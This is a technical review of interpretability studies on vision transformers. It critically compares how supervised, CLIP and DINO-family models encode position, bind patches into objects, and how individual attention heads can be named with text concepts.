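The −1 in the top token's positional part comes from averaging two images in which fur is more common at the bottom, not from height itself. In real photographs, people similarly cluster near the centre and sky fills the upper part, as Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*. The "positional" part of a token therefore contains both its location and whatever usually appears there.

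### The energy of an interaction

With three possible parts for the attending token and three for the attended token, each attention score is a sum of nine kinds of term. (One formula in the main text leaves out the mixed terms, but the appendix includes them.) BFD measures the size of each kind by its energy. For mode $n$, with part $f$ on the query side and part $g$ on the key side, the energy over all pairs of tokens in an image is

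$$E_n(f,g) = \sum_{i,j} \left[(f_i \cdot u_n)\; \sigma_n\; (v_n \cdot g_j)\right]^2 .$$

Suppose a mode of strength 1 has fur as its query direction and height as its key direction, so that furry patches attend upwards. In image 1, the content remainders of the two tokens have components −1 and 1 along the query direction, and the positional parts have components 1 and −1 along the key direction. The content-to-position energy is therefore $(1+1)\times(1+1) = 4$. The other energies follow in the same way, and image 2 gives the same values:

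| Query part | Key part: layer mean | Key part: position | Key part: content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer mean | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Position | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Content | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Content-to-position interaction accounts for 4 of the 48 units of energy, or a twelfth. Position-to-position interaction accounts for the same amount, even though the query direction responds only to fur, because fur happens to be more common at the bottom of the image.

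The terms in the first column of energies have no effect on attention, because the softmax cancels any contribution from the layer mean on the key side. Half of this mode's energy comes from these terms, so energy measures the size of the terms in a score, not their influence on the attention weights.

BFD then averages the two directions of each mixed interaction, which leaves six types of interaction. Averaging makes the results easier to plot, but it combines "fur attends to the top" with "the top attends to fur". It also combines content-to-layer energy, which the softmax cancels, with layer-to-content energy, which is a general preference for certain content.

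We calculate an interaction's share of a layer's energy by adding its energy over all modes and heads and dividing by the total for all interactions. The formula in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* instead divides an interaction's energy in each mode by that interaction's total over the modes of one head. The values for each interaction then sum to 1, so they can show which modes carry the content-content energy, but not whether there is more of it than position-position energy. The paper's layer profiles compare interactions with each other, so they must use a different denominator.

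### What the position probe can check

To validate the split, the study trained linear classifiers to identify a token's exact position on the grid. For DINOv2, 5,000 images with 256 patches each provided 1.28 million tokens. Given whole tokens, the classifiers were almost perfect in the early layers of both the supervised ViT and DINOv2. Accuracy fell earlier in the supervised model and was much lower than DINOv2's in layers 5 to 8, but it ended at about 20% in both. Chance accuracy is about 0.5% or less, so even the last layers retain much positional information.

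Given only the content remainder, the classifiers did no better than chance. This sounds like strong support, but the arithmetic guarantees it. Subtracting the average token at each position leaves every position with an average of zero. When a softmax classifier for $K$ positions starts with zero weights, the gradient for position $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{all tokens}} r \;-\; \sum_{\text{tokens at } p} r \;=\; 0 ,$$

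and because the loss is convex, no other weights can achieve a lower loss than uniform guessing. (This assumes that the same images supply the averages and the classifier's data, as they seem to here.) The result confirms that the subtraction was done correctly. It doesn't rule out positional information in a nonlinear form. If tokens in the centre vary more between images than those in the corners, for example, the size of the remainder is a clue to position.

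A probe also can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, tested this by intervening on three supervised ViTs and DINO. They learned a sparse dictionary of the tokens entering the third layer and looked for features that responded to particular rows or columns. Each model had about 20. In the main supervised model, most of these features responded to one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together these bands tiled the grid. Setting the features to zero reduced the accuracy of a position probe from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing the same number of random features left it at 99.1%. Moving the features between patches, with the image unchanged, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points.

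Supervised ViTs therefore depend heavily on position, at least in their early layers, where they store it much as DINO does, with separate features for rows and columns. But every ViT has to learn about the layout of the image, so this similarity doesn't show whether the models relate the same things to each other.

### Attention energy in a supervised ViT and DINOv2

The main comparison in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* is between a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B/14 with registers, using 5,000 ImageNet validation images. In both models, content-content and content-position interactions together account for most of the attention energy, especially in deeper layers. DINOv2 has more content-position energy than the supervised model in every layer, though the paper gives no number for the difference.

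A content-position mode might match a feature such as an animal's face with a region of the frame. DINOv2's masking task may explain why it has more energy in these modes. A hidden patch enters the network with its position but none of its content, so the first queries from that patch have to use position to find content elsewhere. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the extra energy comes from masking rather than the absence of labels, and there would be no reason to expect it in MoCo v3 or CLIP.

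DINOv2 also spreads its energy over more modes. The study measures this with the stable rank of the query-key matrix,

$$\frac{\sum_n \sigma_n^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is 1 if a head has a single mode and 64 if it has 64 equally strong ones. A head with two modes of strengths 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.1, while two equal modes would give 2. DINOv2's stable rank is substantially higher in all layers, and its singular values decline more slowly. The supervised model concentrates its content energy in a few strong modes, whereas DINOv2 distributes it widely, and in deeper layers even its weak modes increasingly carry content. Some of the difference in stable rank could come from the learned gains in layer normalisation.

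To examine specialisation, the study places each of a model's 9,216 modes in a triangle whose corners represent layer-mean, position and content interactions. A mixed interaction counts towards both of its corners. In both models most modes lie close to a corner, with slightly tighter clustering in DINOv2. The main text concludes that both single modes and whole heads specialise, and that this is a general property of multi-head attention. But the appendix locates the fine-grained specialisation in "individual modes rather than at the level of whole heads".

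The choice of denominator could exaggerate the clustering. Suppose a head has 99 units of content energy and 1 unit of position energy, and one of its modes has 1% of the content energy and 10% of the position energy. In raw units, this mode has about ten times as much content energy as position energy. But if the triangle uses shares within each interaction, as the appendix seems to imply, the mode appears close to the position corner. Repeating the plot with raw energies, and with randomly rotated modes as a control, would show how much of the specialisation is real.

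Even if all these measurements are accurate and content dominates in both models, their attention may relate quite different concepts. "Content" covers anything that varies between images at a fixed position, including colour, lighting, texture and object identity. The paper illustrates content modes from DINOv2, such as one linking ears to snouts, but does not look for their counterparts in the supervised model.

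The comparison also covers only two checkpoints, which differ in training data, patch size and registers as well as in objective. The supervised model's lack of registers could matter a lot. If the model has artifact tokens, they fall into the content remainder because their locations change from image to image. Energy is a squared quantity, so a few such tokens could account for much of it.

### Two descriptions of mode alignment

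The study also multiplies the cosine between a mode's query and key directions by the mode's strength. The main text and figure caption describe the result inconsistently. According to the main text, the supervised model's modes are highly aligned and "nearly symmetric", while DINOv2's are less aligned, particularly in the middle layers. According to the caption, alignment starts high in both models and approaches zero with depth, and the supervised model has many modes with negative values.

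The two descriptions could both be true if the text refers to the size of the alignment and ignores its sign. A head that only makes furry patches attend less to other furry patches has a perfectly symmetric query-key matrix, but its left and right singular directions are opposite, with a cosine of −1. Such a head does the reverse of grouping, so an argument about which tokens attend to each other can't ignore the sign.

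The caption is probably more reliable than the text, because it matches the decline with depth that Pan and colleagues found. The text also misplaces the figure's panels, which suggests that it describes an earlier version of the figure. Either way, the claim that asymmetric modes are a "fingerprint" of self-supervised attention needs a clearer measurement to support it.

### The spatial grid in later layers

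The two models differ most clearly in the positional part itself. For each layer, the study plotted the positional parts of all patches along their three main directions of variation. In DINOv2, the points form a nearly flat sheet in every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised model, the sheet has collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

Probes can still recover exact positions from the supervised model well above chance, so the collapse doesn't mean that the model has lost one of the two dimensions. Such a plot shows only the largest variations. Average content may also cause some of the collapse. If tokens in the supervised model mostly represent the object to be classified, and objects are usually in the middle of the frame, the average token will differ mainly along one dimension, from the centre to the edges. This guess would be easy to test by computing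 the averages on images with no typical layout.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, used images of that kind for a related test. For each image, they fitted a linear regression from the final patch tokens to the patches' horizontal and vertical coordinates, using about 2.5% of the patches, and tested it on the rest. Their main dataset is 100 microscope images, mostly of materials that look alike throughout the frame, and they also used textures and random noise. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and values around zero or below mean the regression is useless. All the models below are of Base size.

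| Model | Training objective | Microscope images | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Self-distillation | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation with masked patches | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| MAE | Missing pixels | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Supervised ViT | Class labels | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DeiT | Class labels | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | Image-text contrast | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

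The contrast between DINOv2 and the supervised ViT therefore holds on images where content reveals little about position. Pawlowsky and colleagues also found that the $R^2$ for DINOv2 stays fairly constant across layers. This is compatible with the BFD probes, which ended at about 20% in both models. Those probes were trained on thousands of images and could pick up faint positional signals, while a regression fitted to a small sample of patches from one image can detect position only if it is prominent. Positional information is probably present in the final tokens of both models but much stronger in DINOv2's.

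Pawlowsky and colleagues count CLIP as supervised, although it is trained contrastively. On this measure, it behaves like the models trained on class labels, and DINOv2 is a poor substitute for a contrastive model. They suggest that the segmentation network SAM scores high because training for a task that needs detail at every location may preserve position, while classification and captioning concern the whole image. The same explanation might apply here, though it fits DINO less well, because DINO's loss uses only the class token.

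The study by Yu and colleagues includes MoCo v3, which the table doesn't. They grouped the keys, queries, values and output tokens of ten types of model into clusters, using photographs from the COCO-Stuff dataset, and checked whether the clusters followed objects or locations. They measured clustering by location as $I(P;C)/H(C)$, the information that a pixel's position $P$ gives about its cluster $C$, divided by the entropy of the clusters. In DINOv2, MAE and other models with a masking objective, the keys clustered strongly by location. In MAE, for example, the bottom-left corner of every image fell into the same cluster. DINO's keys clustered much less by location. Keys and queries from the masking models also segmented objects notably worse than those from the other models, which include MoCo v3, CLIP and the supervised ViT.

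This supports the idea that masking is why position plays a large role in DINOv2's attention. DINO's final tokens contain almost as much positional information as DINOv2's, but its keys are organised more by what the patches show. Keys are half of what determines attention, so a BFD comparison of MoCo v3 with DeiT could well find a smaller difference in content-position energy than that between DINOv2 and the supervised ViT.

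### The argument about holistic shape

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* uses these results to explain why DINOv2 is better at recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested that ability with pairs of images generated from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, say, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine categories, guessing would score about 1%. DINOv2-B/14 scored 61.11% and a supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.61%.

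The proposed explanation is that DINOv2 keeps its spatial grid while gradually changing the content of its tokens. To check for the change in content, the study correlated the content remainders between each pair of layers. In DINOv2, the early and late remainders were much less correlated than the whole tokens, so the lasting positional part had hidden a considerable change in content. In the supervised model, the early and late remainders stayed highly correlated. In the paper's interpretation, DINOv2 places an eye in the context of a face, while the supervised model merely sharpens its representation of the eye.

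A low correlation shows that the content vectors changed, but not that they gained information from other parts of the object. The feedforward steps, which work on each patch separately, could also lower the correlation. Any property that differs between two models, including the amount of training data, will correlate with their shape scores.

Doshi and colleagues' other results make the explanation less convincing. SigLIP, a contrastive image-text model with a different loss from CLIP's, scored 77.78% with the same model size and patch size as the supervised ViT. Its ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same (74.96%, compared with 76.35%), so general ability can't account for the gap. If SigLIP's final tokens, like CLIP's, contain little positional information, then a model can recognise arrangements without keeping a strong positional grid to the end. SigLIP might still keep one through its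 middle layers, where it matters most to the explanation.

Better evidence that attention itself matters comes from Doshi and colleagues, who restricted attention in one part of DINOv2 at a time. The shape score dropped sharply, mainly in the middle layers, when patches could attend only to others within one or two steps, but hardly changed when they could attend only to patches further away. The supervised ViT depended less on long-range attention. These results show that DINOv2 needs information from distant patches, but because the interventions selected patches by distance, they don't show whether position or content makes attending to those patches useful.

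BFD makes a more specific experiment possible. A researcher could subtract the positional part from the tokens in DINOv2's middle layers, or move it between patches as Mannes and colleagues did with their positional features, and measure the shape score again. Removing a random component of equal size would be the control. If only the positional change reduced the score, the preserved grid would be a cause of DINOv2's ability. Repeating the experiment on SigLIP would show whether a contrastive model also depends on its grid.

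## How well each model represents which patches belong to one object

In a photograph of two zebras, patches on a leg and a head may both look like zebra but belong to different animals. Cognitive scientists call the ability to work out which parts go together object binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for it with a probe, a small classifier that takes two patch tokens from a frozen model and predicts whether they lie on the same object. The probe's accuracy is another summary statistic that describes the tokens, so claims about attention need separate evidence.

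### Why the probe multiplies the two tokens

Let $x$ and $y$ be two tokens from the same layer, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\sigma(w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b).$$

A linear probe can't compare the two tokens in a pair. If every patch on object A has the token $x_A$ and every patch on object B has $x_B$, the probe's score for a mixed pair is the average of its scores for A with A and B with B. A probe that classifies both of those pairs as same-object must therefore classify the mixed pair as same-object too.

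The quadratic probe is

$$\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b), \qquad W_2 = S W_1,$$

where $W_1$ has far fewer rows than columns and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones, which makes the score the same in either order. With $x_A = (1, 0)$, $x_B = (0, 1)$ and identity matrices for the weights, same-object pairs score 1 and mixed pairs score 0, so a bias of $-0.5$ separates them.

This is the bilinear form of a query-key score, with $W_1$ as the query weights and $W_2$ as the key weights. A head with these weights would make patches attend to their own object. Real heads may not do this, because their training did not use object outlines.

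Li and colleagues compared the quadratic probe with simpler ones. A diagonal version multiplies each coordinate of $x$ only by the same coordinate of $y$. Pointwise probes map the two tokens to probability distributions $p$ and $q$, over either object classes or object identities, and use $p \cdot q$ as the score. In DINOv2-Large, on scenes from ADE20K, the full quadratic probe beat all of these from the middle layers onwards. Its advantage over the diagonal version suggests that the information is spread across coordinates, and its advantage over the class probe suggests that the tokens hold more than the object's class.

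### Accuracy by training objective

Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The conference version of the study by Li and colleagues gives these results for the quadratic probe at each model's best layer:

| Model | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Points above 72.6% | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 14.1 | 86.7 |
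| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 14.9 | 87.5 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 17.6 | 90.2 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 16.2 | 88.8 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 11.6 | 84.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 10.3 | 82.9 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 3.7 | 76.3 |

The conference version's abstract agrees with the table. A preprint version assigns the numbers in the last three rows to different models: 84.2% to CLIP, 82.9% to MAE and 76.3% to the supervised model. Its abstract therefore describes binding as markedly weaker in supervised models, and anyone who read only the preprint would draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of training with labels. The conference version is more credible because the preprint's appendix describes MAE as close to the baseline. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), a follow-up, also found MAE's signal near chance on another dataset.

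The supervised model and CLIP perform about equally on this test. The 1.3-point gap between the two checkpoints is too small to rank them, and the difference in their best layers is not very informative because accuracy in both is fairly constant across depth. In DINOv2-Large, by contrast, accuracy rises through the middle layers and peaks in a late layer.

DINOv2's lead may be partly due to how the models received the images. DINOv2 processed the whole scene at 518 by 518 pixels. To give CLIP the same grid of patches, Li and colleagues cut the enlarged scene into crops of 224 by 224 pixels. Two patches of the same sofa could therefore fall into different crops, and CLIP's attention can't carry information between crops.

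Li and colleagues offer a reason for each result but tested none of them. They say DINO-style training rewards features that persist across views of the same objects (they call its loss contrastive, though it has no negatives). Captions such as "the red car" may pull together CLIP's patches of that car, and class labels may supply useful signals about object identity. These explanations aren't worth much, because they were reversed along with the table's labels. In the preprint, Li and colleagues argued that class labels should produce weak binding because they name only the main object in an image, and that reconstruction should produce strong binding because filling in a patch requires knowing which object it belongs to.

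### Identical shapes and continuous outlines

The ranking changes on simpler images. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of probe on pictures of two identical coloured blobs placed close together. MAE came first with 99.0%, ahead of DINOv2 (98.7%), a supervised ViT-B/16 (95.5%), CLIP ViT-B/16 (91.3%) and DINO (91.2%). MAE can therefore tell objects apart in at least some images, despite its poor result on natural scenes. The blobs share their colour and shape, so location matters more, and MAE's tokens contain a lot of positional information.

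Tartaglini and Lepori tested whether the models use continuity, the tendency of an unbroken outline to belong to one object. They rotated or shuffled the patches within the blobs, which breaks the outline but preserves the colours. Accuracy fell by at least 10.8 points in the supervised model and 10.0 in CLIP. Some of the fall may have occurred because the probe was trained only on intact images.

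Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They moved one patch of a blob's outline in and out of line and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours, compared with a rotated version of the same patch. Every trained model had heads that attended more when the outline joined up, mostly in the first four layers. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages often reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and this difference was usually larger than when random heads were replaced. They call this result preliminary.

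This is better evidence of a shared concept than equal probe accuracies, because the same stimuli identify heads that respond to the same nameable property in both supervised and contrastive models. But the experimenters chose the property in advance, and it is a property of early vision, where the models already looked similar on other measures.

### Object, class or position?

Li and colleagues made an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat to test whether DINOv2 distinguishes individual objects or only kinds of object. In DINOv2-Large, the probe's scores depended on surface appearance in early layers and on the individual object in the middle layers, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. Scores for the two identical cars were near 0 before layer 12 but had a strong peak at 1 by the last layer. The error in decoding a patch's coordinates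 also rose markedly at layer 21, and Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate similar objects and later discards the positional information.

In another image, Li and colleagues subtracted the tokens of one car from the matching tokens of three identical copies. The differences formed three separate clusters along only three directions, which they interpret as a compact code for object identity. Position could produce the same clusters, because the copies differ only in location and moving every patch of a car by the same amount may shift all its tokens in a similar way. Li and colleagues also prove that only position can make identical patches behave differently in a transformer layer.

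The headline accuracies hardly test whether a model represents which patches belong to one object. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the procedure for choosing patch pairs from ADE20K and found that only 1.0% of pairs came from two different objects of the same category. A probe could get all of these pairs wrong and still score 99%. The similar results for CLIP and the supervised ViT may therefore mainly show that both represent categories.

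### The effect of distance

Singal asked whether the probe connects distant parts of an object as reliably as neighbouring ones. He used three probes on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large: the bilinear one, a linear probe on the products of matching coordinates, and a small neural network that receives those products and the absolute differences. For two patches of the same object at distance $d$, the predicted probability followed

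$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls and $c$ is the floor it approaches. On the largest objects in DINOv3, the probability dropped from 0.74 for patches less than 3 steps apart to 0.50 for those 22 to 32 steps apart. All three probes showed a decline, of between 0.19 and 0.44. On COCO, CLIP had a similar curve to DINOv3, with $\lambda \approx 7.6$ compared with 5.5 and floors of about 0.42 and 0.43. Singal didn't test a supervised model.

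He attributes the decline to the representation because it doesn't depend on the type of probe. But he trained all three probes on pairs balanced by label, not by distance. Nearby patches are more likely to share an object, so any probe that can detect distance should learn to give distant pairs a lower probability, even if the tokens represent objects perfectly. The floor is also hard to interpret without knowing what probability the probe gives to patches on different objects at the same distance.

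Singal found that the probes were less likely to recognise that two patches lay on different objects when those objects had the same class, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gaps were only 4.8 and 6.0 points for a classifier that thresholds the cosine similarity between the tokens, so feature similarity leaves about 9 and 6 points unexplained. Matching the pairs by distance or object size hardly changed the trained probe's gap. Singal takes this as evidence that the probe detects more than overlapping features. That seems right, but part of what it detects is the object's class, which is a reason to doubt that it measures binding.

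### Shuffling the binding component

To check whether the network uses the information the probe finds, Li and colleagues multiplied each token in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large by the probe's matrix to get a "binding vector". They shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image, then retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the altered tokens.

| Change | Labelling classes (mIoU, %) | Separating objects (mIoU, %) | DINO loss |
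|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half the vectors shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Each vector moved halfway to its object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Each vector replaced by its object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

mIoU is intersection over union, averaged over classes or objects. Shuffling harms object separation most, as expected if the vectors carry binding information. Averaging within objects improves separation, but some improvement is unsurprising because the averaging uses the true outlines.

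Li and colleagues did not shuffle another component of the same size as a control, so the damage might come from disturbing the tokens in general. The binding vector is a linear function of the whole token, so it probably also contains ordinary features. The paper lists the assumption that binding information separates cleanly from other features among its limitations. The ablation covered only DINOv2, so we don't know whether CLIP or a supervised ViT depends on its binding component to the same extent.

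### Does attention use what the probe finds?

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding information as how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. A trained probe can only underestimate this quantity, because a better probe might recover more. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, as MAE's results on the blobs illustrate. High accuracy shows that it is available, but later layers may not use it.

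Li and colleagues correlated the probe's scores in one layer with the attention weights in the next, using an image of two identical cars and a boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so the scores account for about 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. These correlations are compatible with a few heads relying on object membership, but they are much too weak to support the abstract's claim that the signal "actively guides attention". They could also arise because something else, such as the distance between patches, affects both the scores and the attention weights.

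Sabri and colleagues test the model's own queries, keys and attention weights rather than training a probe. Each pair of patches lies either on one object or on two objects of the same category, with equal numbers of each type at every distance and direction. Category and proximity therefore can't distinguish the two types of pair. The Odd-One-Out measurements, by contrast, pool all the identical distractors into one "same kind" category. For each model, Sabri and colleagues chose the best head on 102 images and tested it on others. They report AUC, the probability that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair, where guessing would give 0.5.

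| Model | Natural scenes, trained probe (%) | Identical blobs, trained probe (%) | Same-category objects in COCO, attention (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84.2 | 95.5 | 0.625 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 91.3 | 0.746 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 99.0 | 0.765 |
| DINO | – | 91.2 | 0.608 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 98.7 | 0.738 |

The first column is for Large models and the other two are for Base models. CLIP and the supervised model score almost the same with the trained probe on natural scenes, but their scores are far apart in the last column. Perhaps the supervised model's tokens distinguish individual objects but its heads make little use of this. Or perhaps its tokens mostly represent class, which is enough for the natural scenes but useless for same-category pairs. Training the quadratic probe on the pairs of Sabri and colleagues would help to decide between these explanations. DINO, which is trained without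 labels, also scores low, so the weakness isn't limited to models trained on labels.

Sabri and colleagues also found how the better heads tell which patches belong to one object. Patches on one person, even those that look different, tend to attend to the same region of the image because their queries favour keys from that region. To test this, they changed the part of a query that selects a location, so that a patch on person A matched a patch on person B in that part. They then measured the attention on B minus the attention on A. In CLIP's chosen head this difference rose from $-0.54$ to $+0.31$, and in DINOv2's from $-0.50$ to $+0.22$, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. In the supervised model's chosen head it rose only from $-0.15$ to $-0.06$, but in another of that model's heads, which the selection procedure picks more often when the images are divided differently,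 it rose from $-0.37$ to $+0.10$. The supervised model and CLIP therefore both have heads that find an object by its location, though CLIP's distinguish individuals much better.

Unlike probe accuracy, these edits show that a head uses the information, but not that the rest of the network relies on that head. After the edit in DINOv2, two later heads that also distinguish individuals shifted their attention slightly towards person B but still attended more to person A.

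## Naming the concepts that attention heads write

The value-output matrix determines what information a head passes on from the tokens it attends to. Researchers can name this information fairly directly in CLIP, because its text encoder maps sentences into the same vector space as images. They can check whether a head's output points towards "a photo with the letter V" or "an image with dogs". Supervised ViTs, MoCo v3 and the DINO models have no text encoder. To name their heads in the same way, researchers first have to translate the outputs into CLIP's space, and the translation may create some of the resemblance they find between models.

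### Isolating one head's contribution

The approach began with Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, who studied three OpenCLIP models. Since every layer adds its result to the residual stream, the final class token is the sum of its starting value, the outputs of all heads and the outputs of all feedforward steps. CLIP normalises this sum and multiplies it by a projection matrix to get the image vector. For any one image, the normalisation only rescales and shifts the coordinates, so we can apply it to each term separately. If a matrix $P$ stands for both steps, and we leave out constant shifts, the direct contribution of one head to the image vector is

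$$c = P \sum_j A_j\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $A_j$ is the weight that the class token gives to token $j$.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which contributions matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet images and measuring classification accuracy. (CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name with the most similar text vector.) Replacing all the feedforward contributions in ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention contributions of every layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when they replaced those of the last four as well.

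The other parts of the network still affect the image vector indirectly, because they shape the tokens that the late heads read. The test removes only their direct contribution. The method also covers only what heads write to the class token, so it can't be used to name what a fish patch receives from a person patch.

### Choosing texts with TextSpan

TextSpan, the algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, describes a head by finding texts that account for how its output varies between images. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions generated with ChatGPT and projects their text vectors onto the space in which the head's outputs lie. It computes the variance of $t \cdot c_k$ for each text vector $t$ over the head's outputs $c_k$ for many images, and selects the text with the highest variance. It then removes that text's direction from all outputs and remaining text vectors, and repeats the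 selection.

The removal step prevents the list from filling with near-synonyms. Suppose a head's output varies independently along a colour axis, with variance 9, and a shape axis, with variance 4. The candidates are "red" at $(1, 0)$, "round" at $(0, 1)$ and "red ball" at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their variances are 9, 4 and $0.64 \times 9 + 0.36 \times 4 = 7.2$, so TextSpan selects "red" first. Removing the colour axis then reduces "red ball" to $(0, 0.6)$ and its variance to 1.44, so "round", which still has a variance of 4, comes second.

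In ViT-L/14, the top texts for many of the 64 heads in the last four layers had an obvious theme. One head's texts were about shapes ("a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle", "an oval"), and other heads' texts were about letters, numbers of people, textures or animals. But some heads had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that they may have one only in combination with other heads, or that the pool of descriptions may lack the right texts.

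With 60 texts per head, and everything outside these 64 heads replaced by averages, the model still classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly. This accuracy alone is not strong evidence for the descriptions, because the output of a head in ViT-L/14 has only 64 dimensions, and any 60 independent directions would cover almost all of it. The descriptions also gave higher accuracy than single common words or random directions at every list length, including 10, which is better evidence for them.

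The names also helped with editing the model. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and models often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose texts were about places and replaced their contributions with averages. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L/14. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so the choice of heads mattered. The gain was much smaller in the larger ViT-H/14, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

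### Naming directions from the weights

TextSpan's lists depend on the images used, so a head that responds to something rare in ImageNet could get a misleading name. SITH, the method in *From Weights to Concepts*, instead starts from the weights and names each direction within a head separately.

It first absorbs the learned gains of layer normalisation into the weights, which removes one source of ambiguity in the singular vectors. It then forms each head's value-output matrix and decomposes it:

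$$W_O W_V = \sum_n \sigma_n\, v_n u_n^\top .$$

In each mode, $u_n$ is a direction that the head reads from the attended tokens and $v_n$ is the direction that it writes in response. The output for token $i$ is therefore

$$o_i = \sum_n \sigma_n \Big( \sum_j A_{ij}\; u_n \cdot x_j \Big)\, v_n .$$

SITH next passes $v_n$ through CLIP's final normalisation and projection, as if it were an image. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, so SITH subtracts the average image vector from the projected direction and the average text vector from each concept. The average image vector comes from a large dataset of photographs, although *From Weights to Concepts* describes SITH as data-free. SITH still relies on data much less than TextSpan does, since it needs only this one vector.

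The last step is to express the projected direction $\hat v$ as a combination of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. With the concept vectors as the columns of $G$, the aim is to find weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat v - G w \rVert^2 \le \epsilon, \quad w \ge 0 ,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of concepts with non-zero weight. Checking every combination would take far too long, so the algorithm, called COMP, adds one concept at a time. Let $r$ be the part of $\hat v$ that the concepts chosen so far leave unexplained, and let $S$ be the set of those concepts. COMP adds the concept $g$ with the highest value of

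$$r \cdot g + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} g \cdot s ,$$

and then refits all the weights. The first term is the usual criterion in this kind of search, which goes by the name of matching pursuit. The second favours concepts that resemble those already chosen.

For example, suppose the first concept is "scarlet" and $\lambda$ is 0.3, as in most of the experiments. "Telephone" has a product of 0.30 with the unexplained part and a similarity of 0.1 to "scarlet", while for "crimson" these values are 0.20 and 0.8 respectively. Ordinary matching pursuit would choose "telephone", but COMP chooses "crimson" because it scores $0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44$, compared with $0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33$ for "telephone". The resulting list is easier to read, but if the direction also responded to telephones, the list would not show it.

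### How well the names fit

Head 8 in the last layer of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 deals with colours. Its strongest mode writes a direction that COMP describes as "pink red" (weight 0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14). The next three modes write purple, blue and orange. The head also reads colours, but different ones. For example, the mode that writes blue reads yellow. It is unclear why a yellow patch should make the image vector bluer. Names for the reading directions are probably less reliable, because SITH interprets them with a projection that CLIP learned for its final output.

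*From Weights to Concepts* scores the descriptions on fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts, and interpretability is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the concepts belong together. Taking the concepts closest to the direction gave coherent lists with low fidelity, and adding more concepts barely helped. Ordinary matching pursuit gave high fidelity but more disjointed lists. COMP balanced the two better, and both scores improved towards the last layer, but no method reconstructed every direction fully, even with 50 concepts. COMP's second term rewards similar concepts, so its good interpretability scores are expected. They show that the list is coherent but don't establish that the direction is.

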